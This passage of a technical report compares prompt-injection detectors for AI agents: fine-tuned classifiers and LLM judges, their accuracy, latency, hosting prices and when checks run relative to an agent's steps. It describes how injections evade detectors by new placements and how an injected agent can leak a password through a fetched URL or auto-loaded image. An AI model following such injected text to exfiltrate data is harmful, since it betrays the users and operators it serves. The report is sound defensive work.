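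Fine-tuning saves time because the model learns the detection policy during training, so it doesn't need long instructions with every page or written reasoning to reach a good verdict. It also returns a score, so the operator can tune its threshold. The general-purpose judges in this test returned only a label, and Zhang and colleagues consider their outputs too poorly calibrated for such tuning. Long pages don't slow the fine-tuned model much because it checks chunks in parallel, and running the check while the agent plans can hide the remaining delay.

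Most of the advantage probably comes from the training data. Zhang and colleagues expect that most of the other models would match or beat BrowseSafe if someone fine-tuned them on the same pages. They also trained versions of the model with parts of the data held out, to see how well the detection carried over to unfamiliar pages:

| Held out of training | F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.905 |
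| Some websites | 0.935 |
| Some attack types | 0.863 |
| Some injection placements | 0.788 |

The model handled new websites well, but when injections were placed where it had not seen them in training, it did worse than Haiku 4.5 did on the standard test without task-specific training. The comparison is loose because the two scores come from different sets of pages, but the weakness matters because attackers can choose new placements. According to TechTalks' *Vulnerability in Perplexity’s BrowseSafe shows why single models can’t stop prompt injection*, an outside red team later got 36% of its attacks past the released model.

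Coverage of the release made the model sound somewhat better than it was. The Decoder repeated the company's claim of a 91% detection rate, but that figure matches the model's balanced accuracy. Its recall, the share of attacks it caught, was 84%.

### Whether reasoning earns its delay

A budget of about 1,000 thinking tokens raised Sonnet 4.5's F1 on BrowseSafe-Bench from 0.807 to 0.862, and raising the budget to 32,000 added almost nothing. The improvement came from fewer false positives. The false-positive rate fell from 26% to 6%, which outweighed a drop in recall of about five percentage points. Similarly, moving GPT-5 mini from minimal to low reasoning cut its false-positive rate from about 28% to 4%, with hardly any change in recall.

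Other models gained little from more reasoning. At every reasoning budget, Haiku 4.5 had an F1 between 0.805 and 0.810 and flagged more than a quarter of the harmless pages. GPT-5's F1 rose only from 0.849 to 0.855 between minimal and medium reasoning, then fell to 0.840 at the high setting. An operator can't assume that a slower setting is more accurate, even within one model family.

*Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026) compared seven judges in March 2026. Their test set has 770 harmless prompts from the Singapore government's chatbots and 159 attacks that an automated red-teaming system generated against those chatbots. Each judge had to write a draft classification and criticize it before giving a verdict with a confidence level. The false-alarm counts below follow from the published precision (the share of flags that are correct)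 and recall.

| Judge | Time per prompt | F1 | Recall | False alarms out of 770 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1.44 s | 0.814 | 81% | 29 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 1.52 s | 0.844 | 87% | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.85 s | 0.831 | 90% | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.02 s | 0.854 | 92% | 37 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.67 s | 0.863 | 83% | 15 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4.04 s | 0.871 | 79% | 3 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 5.88 s | 0.863 | 89% | 28 |

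F1 tends to rise with latency, but the gains are small. Compared with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.1 takes 2.5 seconds longer, raises 27 fewer false alarms and misses 13 more attacks. With only 159 attacks, each recall figure is uncertain by about five percentage points either way. Le and colleagues chose Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite for the chatbots' production guardrail. gpt-oss-safeguard, running on the provider Groq, took 0.53 seconds, much less than any of the judges, and its F1 of 0.804 was only slightly lower. The tests used prompts that users type into a chatbot, many of them attempts to obtain forbidden content, so the ranking may not hold for tool outputs.

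Le and colleagues also turned on the models' built-in thinking, and it did not raise F1 for any model they tested. The output formats may explain why this seems to contradict the Sonnet 4.5 result. Their judges already wrote out their reasoning before the verdict. The BrowseSafe-Bench prompt lists the label first and the explanation second, so a model that follows that order without thinking gives its verdict before any reasoning. Some reasoning before the verdict may therefore help, but doing it twice may add little. Haiku 4.5 doesn't fit this explanation, because it gained nothing from thinking on BrowseSafe-Bench either.

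Adding judges is another way to use more computation. Le and colleagues combined the scores of several models running in parallel, so the wait is as long as the slowest model takes and the price is the total for all of them. In cross-validation, the best pair, GPT-5.1 with GPT-5 mini, had an F1 of 0.896, compared with 0.880 for GPT-5.1 alone. Many combinations, including all five sets of four, did worse than the best smaller subset of the same models.

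A debate between models did more harm. *CourtGuard* (Wu and Maslowski, 2025) had one small local model argue that a prompt was harmless and another argue that it was an injection, and a judge then read both arguments. The judge can't start until both are finished, so the wait includes two rounds of writing. On a public set of harmless prompts and jailbreaks, recall was an average of 16 percentage points lower across three models than when the same model was asked directly, and F1 was 9 points lower. Harmless prompts passed somewhat more often. Models this small may be poor at weighing arguments, so a debate between stronger ones could produce different results.

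### Shorter answers from a hosted judge

Liang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the time and price of hosted judges in *CAITLYN*. Their system, also called CAITLYN, sends each text to a language model in two parallel calls with different detection instructions. Each call returns a single line with a label and a confidence score, and the system flags the text if either call flags it. They compared it with an ordinary judge that uses the same model but returns a longer structured answer. Both ran through OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to model providers.

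| Attack set | Ordinary judge: recall | Time | Cost | CAITLYN: recall | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 100% | 3.7 s | $0.00068 | 100% | 2.5 s | $0.00036 |
| ASPI | 76% | 4.0 s | $0.00069 | 76% | 2.4 s | $0.00036 |
| SafeClawBench | 50% | 5.0 s | $0.00083 | 64% | 2.3 s | $0.00031 |
| AgentDefense | 63% | 4.4 s | $0.00076 | 76% | 2.1 s | $0.00031 |

CAITLYN was faster and cheaper on all four sets, and its recall was at least as high. Its false-positive rate was 2.8%, while the ordinary judge flagged no harmless texts. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a shorter answer, because CAITLYN also has more detailed instructions and catches some obvious attacks with simple scripts before it calls a model. The scripts matter little on AgentDojo, where they caught only 3% of the attacks when Liang and colleagues tested them alone.

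A one-line verdict is only a few tokens long, so most of the remaining 2.1 to 2.5 seconds must go to the network, the queue and prefill rather than decode. By comparison, the terse guard in the *SAFETY SENTRY* test answered in 0.15 seconds. If the answer is already short, an operator who wants a faster check has to look at how the model is served.

The way the model is served can also undo the savings. In a separate run of the full system, Liang and colleagues measured 5.2 seconds per check, which they attribute to heavier load at the provider. The cost roughly tripled, to $0.00100. Load wouldn't normally change the price of a token, but fewer discounts for repeated instructions might explain the increase. Recall on SafeClawBench was 82% in that run, against 64% in the first, so small differences between judges in such tests don't mean much. Using only one of the two calls took 2.4 seconds,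 cost $0.00025 and halved the false-positive rate to 1.6%, but lowered recall by zero to seven points, depending on the attack set.

Adding four worked examples to the ordinary judge's prompt raised its time to between 4.7 and 6.8 seconds and lowered its recall on three of the four sets. *Send a SCOUT First* (2026) reports a smaller slowdown for a GPT-4o judge, from 1.46 seconds to 1.6 or 1.7, when the prompt included five retrieved examples. It also reports that latency varied about tenfold across providers, so its judge was chosen mainly for accuracy, with latency used only to break ties.

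### Newer models

All the hosted judges in BrowseSafe-Bench and most of those in Le and colleagues' comparison now have successors. *TideSand* (2026) lists Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra among the models released since February 2026. We can infer little about the new models' latency from the old measurements, but the accuracy problem has persisted.

In *BrowseSafe++*, Zhang and colleagues tested several newer models with the same detection prompt as before. Each model ran at its provider's default reasoning setting and had to return a label and an explanation. The results below are for HTML pages. Recall is approximate because it is calculated from accuracy and FPR, assuming that each model classified equal numbers of harmless and malicious pages.

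| Detector | F1 | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.916 | 97% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.893 | 98% | 21% |
| Jev 1.13 | 0.892 | 92% | 14% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.882 | 99% | 25% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.865 | 80% | 4% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.739 | 98% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned 0.8B detector | 0.983 | 98% | 1% |

Haiku 4.5 had an FPR of 27% on the earlier benchmark and 67% on this one, so scores from the two aren't comparable. The newer general-purpose models missed few injections, except for Opus 5.5, but most of them flagged at least one in seven harmless pages. Refusals also still occur. Claude Fable 5.1, which is not in the table, refused to classify 42% of the malicious HTML pages and 18% of the harmless ones. Counting those refusals as flags would raise its FPR from 6.5% to 23.6%.

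The frontier models and the fine-tuned detector differ even more in price than in accuracy. Checking 1,000 pages cost between $18.95 and $180.61 with the frontier models at list prices, and about $0.18 in rented GPU time with the detector. The detector took 81 milliseconds per page for Markdown and 213 milliseconds for HTML.

Jev, the third model in the table, returns a probability for each question instead of a written answer. In the injection tests in *Just Ask Jev* (2026), calls had a median of 1,686 input tokens and about ten questions each. A call took 0.34 seconds at the median and 1.30 seconds at the 90th percentile, and cost less than $0.0001. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares Jev with GPT-6 Astra on general judging tasks, such as deciding which of two answers is better. Jev's median latency was 0.15 seconds, compared with 1.89 seconds for GPT-6 Astra, whose 95th percentile was 3.86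 seconds. Jev cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgments and GPT-6 Astra cost $12.18. Jev was 1.7 percentage points less accurate on these tasks.

Operators can build a judge like this themselves. *Our Own Jev* (2026) describes open models fine-tuned for general judging that give a verdict in a single forward pass. The median time per session was 176 milliseconds for a 4-billion-parameter version on one A100 and 596 milliseconds for a 27-billion-parameter version on three A100s. At an assumed $1.25 per GPU-hour, they cost about $0.06 and $0.62 per 1,000 sessions, compared with $6.30 for a frontier judge. Nobody has tested these two models on prompt injection, but their timings are close to those expected from prefill alone.

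## Hardware, queues and the price of a check

*Our Own Jev* priced its judges at an assumed $1.25 per GPU-hour. At that price, the cost of a check depends on how busy the GPU is, and checks have to wait when it is busy. Hosted services charge by the amount of text processed, not by time, and their prices differ by a factor of more than 50.

### Memory, precision and processors

A detector's parameters (weights) must stay in memory while it is in service. The memory they need equals the number of parameters, including those in the embedding table, multiplied by the bytes per parameter.

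| Detector | Total parameters | 16-bit weights | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 279 million | 0.56 GB | 0.28 GB | 0.14 GB |
| 8B judge | 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| BrowseSafe | about 30 billion | 60 GB | 30 GB | 15 GB |

The last two columns show the effect of quantization (storing weights at lower precision). The encoder fits on almost any machine without it. At full precision, the 8B judge needs a GPU with more than 16 gigabytes of memory, but at 4 bits it fits on an ordinary gaming card.

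A judge also needs memory for each text it reads, because it stores intermediate results for every token (the key-value cache) to avoid recomputing them as it writes. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cache takes 128 kilobytes per token, or about 0.27 gigabytes for the example agent's 2,048-token tool output. Alongside the model's weights, an 80-gigabyte A100 has room for more than 200 such checks at once, and a 24-gigabyte card for fewer than 30.

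Quantization speeds up generating tokens (decode) more than processing the prompt (prefill). Memory speed limits decode, so cutting the weights from 16 bits to 4 lowers the A100's minimum from 8 milliseconds per token to 2. Arithmetic speed limits prefill, and many servers convert the weights back to 16 bits before multiplying. A judge that returns a one-token verdict does almost no decoding, so it gains little speed. Rounding the weights also shifts the scores slightly, so the operator should check the threshold again after quantizing.

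Small models can run on a CPU if traffic is light. Li (2026), in *Fast Models, Slow Evidence*, timed LAYA, an open model that answers yes/no and multiple-choice questions in one forward pass. The median was 31 milliseconds on an RTX 2080 Ti, an older consumer GPU, and 200 milliseconds on the CPU of an Apple M4. All 1,180 decisions that Li repeated were the same on both. For a single agent with 3-second steps, 200 milliseconds adds less than 7% to each step, though a CPU at that speed can handle only five checks per second. An 8B judge, by contrast, needs 33 trillion operations to read one tool output, which would take 33 seconds on a processor that performs 1 trillion per second.

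### Batching

At Addagada's speeds, a GPU screening the example agent's tool outputs one at a time takes 18.4 milliseconds for each, or 54 checks per second. Screening eight together takes 73.8 milliseconds, or 108 checks per second. Batching therefore doubles throughput, but each check takes four times as long.

Filling the batch can take longer than processing it. If 20 outputs arrive per second at even intervals, the first output in a batch of eight waits 350 milliseconds for the last. A server can avoid most of this delay by starting a batch whenever the GPU is free, using whatever outputs have arrived. Batches then stay small in quiet periods and grow under load, when the operator needs the extra throughput.

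Batching helps a judge most during decode, because the GPU can fetch the weights once per step for the whole batch. An A100 takes at least 1.6 seconds to write 200 tokens of reasoning for one check and only slightly longer to do so for 16 checks together, so batching cuts the GPU time per check to about 0.1 seconds. Each agent still waits at least 1.6 seconds.

Some operators instead put several texts into a single prompt, which saves repeating the instructions. Li sent requests to a DeepSeek model six at a time; the median call took 4.1 seconds and the p95 was 33.8 seconds. In injection screening, an injection in one text could also influence the verdicts on the other five.

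### Waiting for a busy server

Checks also wait because they arrive at irregular times. A server's utilization, *u*, is the share of time it spends working. For a server that handles one check at a time, a standard queueing formula gives

average wait = average time per check × *u* / (1 − *u*)

The formula assumes that checks arrive at random and that the time each one takes varies a lot. If every check took the same time, the average wait would be half as long. The table applies the formula to the encoder, at an average of 18.4 milliseconds per check. The times in the last two columns include the check itself.

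| Utilization | Checks per second | Average wait | Average total | p99 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 | 18 ms | 37 ms | 169 ms |
| 80% | 43 | 74 ms | 92 ms | 424 ms |
| 90% | 49 | 166 ms | 184 ms | 847 ms |
| 95% | 52 | 350 ms | 368 ms | 1,695 ms |

Raising utilization from 80% to 95% yields 19% more checks but makes the average wait almost five times as long. Waits also grow in proportion to the time per check, so at 90% utilization a judge that takes 0.2 seconds per check would have an average wait of 1.8 seconds. A server that enlarges its batches under load can handle more checks before waits rise steeply, but it can't prevent the rise. Agents that issue several tool calls at once lengthen waits further because their checks arrive in bursts.

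### Paying for idle hours

For a detector on the operator's own or rented hardware,

cost per check = hourly hardware price / (checks per second × 3,600 × utilization)

where "checks per second" is the most the machine can do. At $1.25 an hour and 54 checks per second, the encoder would cost $0.0000064 per check at full utilization and twice that at 50%. (Addagada's card, an RTX 4090, usually rents for less than an A100, so $1.25 is probably on the high side.)

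Few detectors run at anywhere near 50% utilization. Suppose a company has 12 agents running for a 40-hour working week. Each makes a check every 3 seconds, which comes to 4 checks per second, or 576,000 a week. A GPU rented around the clock costs $210 a week, so each check costs $0.00036. That is 57 times the price at full utilization, because the GPU is in use only 1.8% of the time.

The company can't rent a machine that is 50 times slower, because it has to handle peak traffic without long queues. It may also want a second GPU in case the first fails, which would double the price of every check.

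Switching the GPU off outside working hours would lower the weekly bill to $50 and the cost per check to $0.000087. The encoder could also share a GPU with another service, since its weights take up only about half a gigabyte. But other traffic can then delay the checks, as Chang and colleagues found when large documents filled the queue of their embedding service.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out capacity in smaller units. *Amazon Bedrock*, the price list for AWS's model-hosting platform, lists an imported 8B model at $0.157 per minute, billed in five-minute blocks, so a single check in an otherwise idle block costs $0.785. The platform shuts the model down after five minutes without a request, and restarting it can take tens of seconds. A synchronous check would delay the example agent for that long, which is enough time for several of its steps.

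### What hosted detectors charge

Groq, which runs models on its own chips, and Google both bill for screening by the token. Groq's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* lists a price of $0.03 per million tokens for the 22M model. LLM Reference's *Using Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M on GroqCloud* listed the 86M version at $0.04 per million in July 2026. Google Cloud's *Model Armor* lists $0.10 per million after the first 2 million tokens each month, which are free and cover 24 runs of the example agent.

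AWS and Microsoft bill in units of up to 1,000 characters. The check for prompt attacks in Bedrock Guardrails costs $0.08 per 1,000 units if the operator buys it alone through a separate interface. According to Classmethod, it returns scores from 0 to 1, including one specifically for prompt injection, so the operator can set a threshold. The broader content filters, which also detect content such as violence and hate, cost $0.15 per 1,000 units. Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety pricing* defines the same 1,000-character unit for Prompt Shields, its injection detector, and Turbo360's *AI Content Safety* puts the rate at $0.38 per 1,000 units.

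English text averages roughly four characters per token, so a 2,048-token output has about 8,200 characters and counts as nine units.

| Service | Price | 2,048 tokens | 40 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq, Prompt Guard 2 22M | $0.03 per million tokens | $0.00006 | $0.002 |
| Groq, Prompt Guard 2 86M | $0.04 per million tokens | $0.00008 | $0.003 |
| Google Model Armor | $0.10 per million tokens | $0.00020 | $0.008 |
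| Bedrock, prompt attacks only | $0.08 per 1,000 units | $0.00072 | $0.029 |
| Bedrock, content filters | $0.15 per 1,000 units | $0.00135 | $0.054 |
| Azure Prompt Shields | $0.38 per 1,000 units | $0.00342 | $0.137 |

Prompt Shields would add about 5% to the $0.07 median cost of a step in Zhu and colleagues' coding sessions, and Groq's 86M model would add about 0.1%. A higher price doesn't guarantee better detection. The consultancy Wavestone found in its *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions* that even the lowest settings of Bedrock Guardrails and Model Armor outperformed Azure's service. Wavestone tested attack prompts, though, and Liu's results suggest that such rankings may not carry over to tool outputs.

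Rounding matters most for short texts. "Password updated." has 17 characters and costs as much to check as a text of 1,000. Forty outputs of 100 characters each count as 40 units if the operator sends them separately but 4 if the operator combines them into one text. An agent that waits for each verdict can't combine outputs, because it receives them one at a time.

List prices also change over time and differ by region. In December 2024, AWS announced an 80% cut for content filters, to the present $0.15, in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024). That implies an earlier price of $0.75, which Microsoft also charged when its service launched, according to Zarfati's *Introducing Azure AI Content Safety* (2023). AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing* for its European cloud lists the content filters at €0.26.

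The lowest prices in the table come with the risk that Groq could withdraw the model at short notice. Groq offers Prompt Guard 2 22M as a preview model, and Groq's *Model Deprecation* advises against using preview models in production for this reason. Groq announced the retirement of Llama Guard 4, another safety classifier from Meta, on February 10, 2026 and shut it down on March 5. With the same notice, an operator using Prompt Guard would have about three weeks to adopt a different detector and choose a new threshold.

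### The network trip

Network delay can vary a lot even for a single service. Li called the hosted judge Jev from two places and measured median latencies of 83 and 325 milliseconds. Those delays would add 3% and 11% to a 3-second step, and a faster detector would not remove the difference.

Long texts can require several requests. Prompt Guard 2's limit of 512 tokens also applies on Groq, so each of the example agent's outputs takes at least four requests, which the operator should send in parallel. *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails*, the documentation for the AISIX gateway, instead describes splitting text into chunks of up to 10,000 characters and sending them to Microsoft one after another. The example agent's output fits into one chunk, but an 80,000-token web page would need about 32. At the 77 milliseconds that Albrethsen and colleagues measured for Microsoft's service on chat turns,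 those calls would take about 2.5 seconds.

### When running a detector is cheaper

Renting a GPU beats paying per check once

checks per hour > hourly hardware price / hosted price per check

provided that the GPU can handle that many. For the encoder, $1.25 divided by Groq's $0.000082 is about 15,300 checks per hour, or 4.2 per second. That is only 8% of the GPU's capacity, so queues would be short.

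An 8B judge needs at least 0.1 seconds of an A100's time to read a tool output. At half the rated speed, the server completes about 5 checks per second if each verdict is one token. AWS sells a close match, Ministral 8B, for $0.15 per million tokens, or $0.00031 per check. gpt-oss-safeguard 20B costs $0.07 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens, so a check with 200 tokens of reasoning costs $0.00018. These figures exclude the judge's instructions.

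| Detector on a $1.25 GPU | Hosted alternative | Break-even, checks per second | Share of capacity | Example agents running nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Groq, Prompt Guard 2 86M | 4.2 | 8% | 13 |
| Encoder | Model Armor | 1.7 | 3% | 5 |
| 8B judge | Ministral 8B | 1.1 | 23% | 3 |
| 8B judge | gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 1.9 | 38% | 6 |

The judge breaks even against Ministral at lower traffic than the encoder does against Groq, because a Ministral check costs more than a Groq check. The judge also runs out of capacity at much lower traffic than the encoder. The last column assumes that agents work day and night. The company whose 12 agents work only in office hours would pay Groq $47 a week for the encoder's checks, less than a quarter of the $210 for a GPU that is always on.

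These thresholds leave out labor, which probably matters more than any of the prices. The GPU costs about $900 a month, and a couple of days of an engineer's time can cost as much. A team that would save $500 a month by running its own encoder should probably keep paying Groq.

On AWS's hosting for imported models, however, the judge would cost more per check than Ministral. At $0.157 per minute, or $9.42 an hour, it would have to complete 8.5 checks per second to match Ministral's price, well above the assumed 5. This hosting makes sense mainly for a fine-tuned judge that no provider sells by the token. The fine-tuned detectors in *BrowseSafe* and *BrowseSafe++* had higher F1 scores than the general-purpose models they were tested against, so accuracy may be a better reason than price to run one's own.

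### Decision models and a miscounted saving

Small models that return a probability for each question are now a product category. *Decision models like Jev don’t explain their answers* (Rao, 2026) lists Jev from TypeSafe AI, Clef from Cloudflare and a Decisions API from OpenAI. Jev costs $0.042 per million tokens, so reading 2,048 tokens costs about $0.00009, almost the same as Prompt Guard 2 86M on Groq.

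*Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026, with Rob Geada and Mac Misiura) compares Jev with Red Hat's guardrails on safety performance, cost and latency. Red Hat, which sells software for running models on a company's own machines, published the article in October 2026. The article presents the choice as one between the flexibility of an LLM judge and the reliability and portability of conventional guardrails. Portability directly affects cost because an operator can move a downloaded classifier onto a half-idle GPU next to the agent, whereas Jev is available only as a hosted service.

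Li compared Jev with LAYA on 11 kinds of decision that software around an agent has to make, such as which tool to call and whether a text contains an injection. For one injection test, Li took 120 passages from forums, financial discussions and Wikipedia and planted an attack in a copy of each. When Li presented the passages as tool output, Jev caught 91% of the attacks with no false alarms. LAYA caught 51% and flagged 10% of the clean passages. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model prompted as a judge, caught 98% with no false alarms. The test had only 120 clean passages, so a detector with a true false positive rate of 2% would have about a 9% chance of raising no false alarms.

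In an earlier version of this test, Li used short user queries as the harmless texts, and labeling them as tool output raised DeepSeek's FPR from 3% to 25%. That result was misleading because a query such as "Unemployment young people Europe" looks strange as the content of an email. With passages that tools might really return, the label made no difference to the FPR of Jev or DeepSeek.

Li's cost error came from a different task, reviewing user requests for harmful content. DeepSeek was the reviewer, and Jev read every request first and released those that looked clearly harmless. The first version of the study reported that this cut costs by 23.9%. It had counted the reviews that DeepSeek no longer had to do but left out the price of Jev's own calls. If DeepSeek alone costs 100, the correct sum is:

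| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek, reviewing 65.6% of requests | 76.1 |
| Jev, reading all requests | 19.6 |
| Total | 95.7 |

The real saving was 4.3%. With a more cautious threshold, Jev sent 75.2% of requests to DeepSeek, and the two together cost 4.7% more than DeepSeek alone. The 4.3% saving was small mainly because DeepSeek cost only $72 per million requests. If DeepSeek had cost ten times as much, Jev would have added only 2% of that cost instead of 19.6%, and the saving would have been about 22%. The pre-screen was more useful for latency, since it released 34% to 41% of requests in about 0.3 seconds, while a review took several seconds.

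Li also chose and evaluated the thresholds on the same data, and so reported that the pre-screen caused no extra misses. When Li chose them on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the pre-screen missed at least one extra harmful request in 47% of the random splits. Thresholds meant to keep misses at 5% let through as many as 17% of harmful requests in some splits.

The first version also described Jev as about ten times slower than LAYA, which was true only for one client location and one GPU. From the better-connected location, Jev took 83 milliseconds, while LAYA took 200 on a CPU. Li also tried to reduce calls to Jev by accepting LAYA's answer whenever it was at least 90% confident. Across the main set of decisions, this saved $16 per million but lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 70.7%. At one decision per tool call, a million decisions cover 25,000 runs of the example agent,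 so the saving is less than a tenth of a cent per run.

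## Checking before, during or after the agent's next step

A faster GPU or a closer server shortens the check itself. An operator can also leave the check as slow as it is and let the agent do something useful in the meantime. How much time this saves depends on when the application needs the verdict. There are three common arrangements:

- Before: the tool output arrives → the detector checks it → the model reads it and plans → the agent acts.
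- During: the tool output arrives → the detector checks it while the model reads it and plans → the application waits for the verdict, if it isn't ready yet → the agent acts.
- After: the tool output arrives → the model reads it and plans → the agent acts → the verdict arrives.

Checking before the agent's next step is synchronous screening, and checking during or after it is asynchronous. According to Vstorm's *Async Guardrails*, the documentation for an add-on to the Pydantic AI agent framework, a check that runs before the model call adds its full duration to the total time. If the check and the call run at the same time, the total is whichever takes longer. A check that runs after the call adds no time.

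When the check runs before the agent's next step, an injection that the detector catches never reaches the main model. The injection could still influence an LLM judge used as the detector, because the judge has to read the text. A check on a tool's output also comes too late to stop the call that produced it, even if that call was harmful.

When the check runs during planning, the injection reaches the model and can corrupt the plan. Suppose the plan is now to email the user's files to an attacker. The application holds the email call until the verdict arrives. If the check flags the page, the application discards the plan, removes the page from the context and asks the model to plan again. The injection has then wasted one step and done nothing else, as long as the application held everything back until the verdict.

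When the check runs after the agent's next step, an injection can make the agent do anything it is able to do before the verdict arrives. With a judge as slow as Sonnet 4.5 was in the *BrowseSafe* tests, the example agent could take at least seven steps in that time. A late verdict can still stop the run, alert someone or trigger a rollback of edited files, but it can't recall a sent email. Late checks are better suited to testing a new detector on live traffic without false alarms interrupting anyone, or to finding attacks that a faster detector missed.

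### What overlap saves and what it wastes

With *c* for the time of the check and *w* for the agent's overlapping work,

added latency = max(0, *c* − *w*)

Take a judge that needs 1.5 seconds and the example agent, whose model needs 3 seconds per step:

| Check runs | Time to next action, clean output | Added latency | Main-model work wasted, flagged output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4.5 s | 1.5 s | none |
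| During | 3 s | none | 1.5 to 3 s |
| After | 3 s | none | 3 s, plus any later steps |

The judge costs the same in every row because it reads the same text and writes the same answer. When it flags an output, the agent takes 4.5 seconds whether the check runs before or during planning, with 1.5 seconds for the verdict and 3 to plan without the page. But if the check runs during planning, the main model has already read the page and started writing when the verdict arrives. If the application cancels the call then, the operator doesn't pay for the tokens the model has not yet written. Otherwise the operator pays for the whole step.

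Discarding steps can cost more than the check. The median step in Zhu and colleagues' coding sessions cost $0.07, so discarding 1% of steps increases the average cost per step by up to $0.0007. A Haiku 5.5 check with a 200-token answer costs about $0.0003.

Running the check during the agent's next step still costs little if the detector rarely flags anything. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration*, part of the documentation for the open-source library NeMo Guardrails, gives an example in which 2% of requests are unsafe. The other 98% avoid the wait, and the application discards the tokens generated for the 2%. At $0.07 per step and 1.5 seconds per check, the discarded tokens cost about $3.40 for each hour of waiting avoided. With a detector that flags 30% of clean outputs, as ProtectAI v2 did on AgentDojo, avoiding an hour of waiting would cost about $72.

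The formula applies to each check separately, so using averages in it underestimates the added delay. When GPT-6 Astra is used as a general-purpose judge, its median check finishes well within a 3-second step, but its p95 is 3.9 seconds, so one check in twenty adds at least 0.9 seconds. CAITLYN took 5.2 seconds under heavier load, which would add an average of at least 2.2 seconds. The agent's steps also vary in length, and a judge that finishes within a 3-second step may not finish within a 1.7-second one. An activation probe avoids most of this uncertainty because it finishes when the main model finishes processing its input.

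### The first action that cannot be undone

Running the check during the agent's next step is safe only while the application can still discard the plan. The application therefore has to wait for the result before the first action that the operator can't reverse, which may not be the next action.

Suppose a web page arrives and the model plans for 3 seconds. The agent then opens a local file, which takes half a second, and the model plans for another 3 seconds before it asks to send an email. If the application waits for the check only before sending the email, the check can run during those 6.5 seconds, so even a 5.2-second check adds no delay. But if the check flags the page, two steps of model work may be wasted instead of one, and the application has to remove everything the agent did after reading the page.

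Holding only writes is not enough, because reads can leak data too. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends pausing for a person's approval before side effects, and gives cancellations, edits and shell commands as examples. Fetching a web page is not among them, but an injection can make the agent open an address on the attacker's server with the user's password at the end of it. The server records the address, so the attacker has the password before any page comes back. A search query sent to an outside service can leak data in the same way.

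Opening a local file is usually safer because the contents stay with the operator until a later action sends them out. The application should hold any action that sends information outside, even if the tool is called "read" or "search". Zhang and colleagues mention that OpenAI's defenses for GPT-5 include preventing live connections after tool calls to limit such leaks.

Displaying text to the user can also leak data. If a chat window loads images automatically, an injected answer can include an image whose address contains stolen data, and the window will request that address as soon as the text appears. Tools that run on the model provider's servers, such as a built-in web search, can also escape a check, because the provider may run them during the model call, before the application receives a response to hold.

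### BrowseSafe's pipeline

In Zhang and colleagues' BrowseSafe pipeline, developers flag every tool that could return untrusted content, such as web pages, emails, calendar events or uploaded files. They generally don't flag tools that only compute something. Whenever a flagged tool finishes, the system runs the classifier while the main model plans its next step.

The classifier reads only raw content. Tool outputs often include text that a model wrote, such as a summary of the page, and the system removes this text first. A summary might omit an injection, and an attacker could exploit this by hiding one in a part of the page that summarizers tend to skip.

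The system classifies the chunks of a long page in parallel, and one positive chunk flags the whole page. The application can act on the first positive chunk, but it can clear a page only after the slowest chunk has finished. If each chunk independently had a 1% chance of being slow, a page of 20 chunks would have an 18% chance of containing at least one slow chunk. Long pages therefore take somewhat longer to clear than short ones, even when the server can process every chunk at once.

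The placeholder that replaces a flagged page has to explain the block, because an agent that saw only a failed call might assume a temporary fault and try again. But the placeholder leaves out details of the attack, because the agent could fall for the injection while describing it to the user, or the agent's answer could help the attacker refine the next attempt.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that when a page is borderline but passes, the detector that scans the agent's next tool call should be stricter. They have not measured how much this helps.

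*BrowseSafe* is unclear about whether the main model has the page while the classifier is checking it. Zhang and colleagues write that detection happens before the agent receives the content, but also that it happens in parallel with planning. The model has little new to plan with until it gets the page, but if it already has the page, the injection may have shaped the plan, and the application must discard that plan as well as replace the tool call. An operator who copies the design has to decide when the model gets the page. The classifier takes under a second per page, so it would finish well within the example agent's 3-second step.

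### What frameworks mean by "parallel"

Most of the common frameworks can run a check in parallel with the model, but they hold back different things until the verdict arrives.

| Framework and setting | What the check reads | What can happen before the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK, parallel (default) | the user's first message | the model uses tokens, and tools may run |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, blocking | the user's first message | nothing |
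| NeMo Guardrails, speculative generation | the input | the model uses tokens |
| LiteLLM, `during_call` | the request | the model uses tokens |
| LiteLLM, `logging_only` | the request and the response | everything |
| Bedrock streaming, synchronous (default) | the response | the user sees nothing from the chunk under review |
| Bedrock streaming, asynchronous | the response | the user sees text as the model writes it |
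| NeMo streaming (default) | the response | the user sees the chunk under review |

By default, OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, the Agents SDK, uses the riskiest of the parallel input checks. OpenAI's *Guardrails* warns that the model may already have used tokens or run tools by the time the check fails. OpenAI recommends blocking checks when starting the main agent would be too costly or risky, and parallel checks when low latency matters more than avoiding wasted work.

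Neither setting does much against indirect injection, because input guardrails check only the user's initial message to the first agent. The SDK has separate tool guardrails, which can reject a tool call before it runs or replace its output afterwards, and the agent has to wait for them. They cover developer-defined function tools, but not tools hosted by OpenAI or the SDK's built-in computer, shell and file-patching tools.

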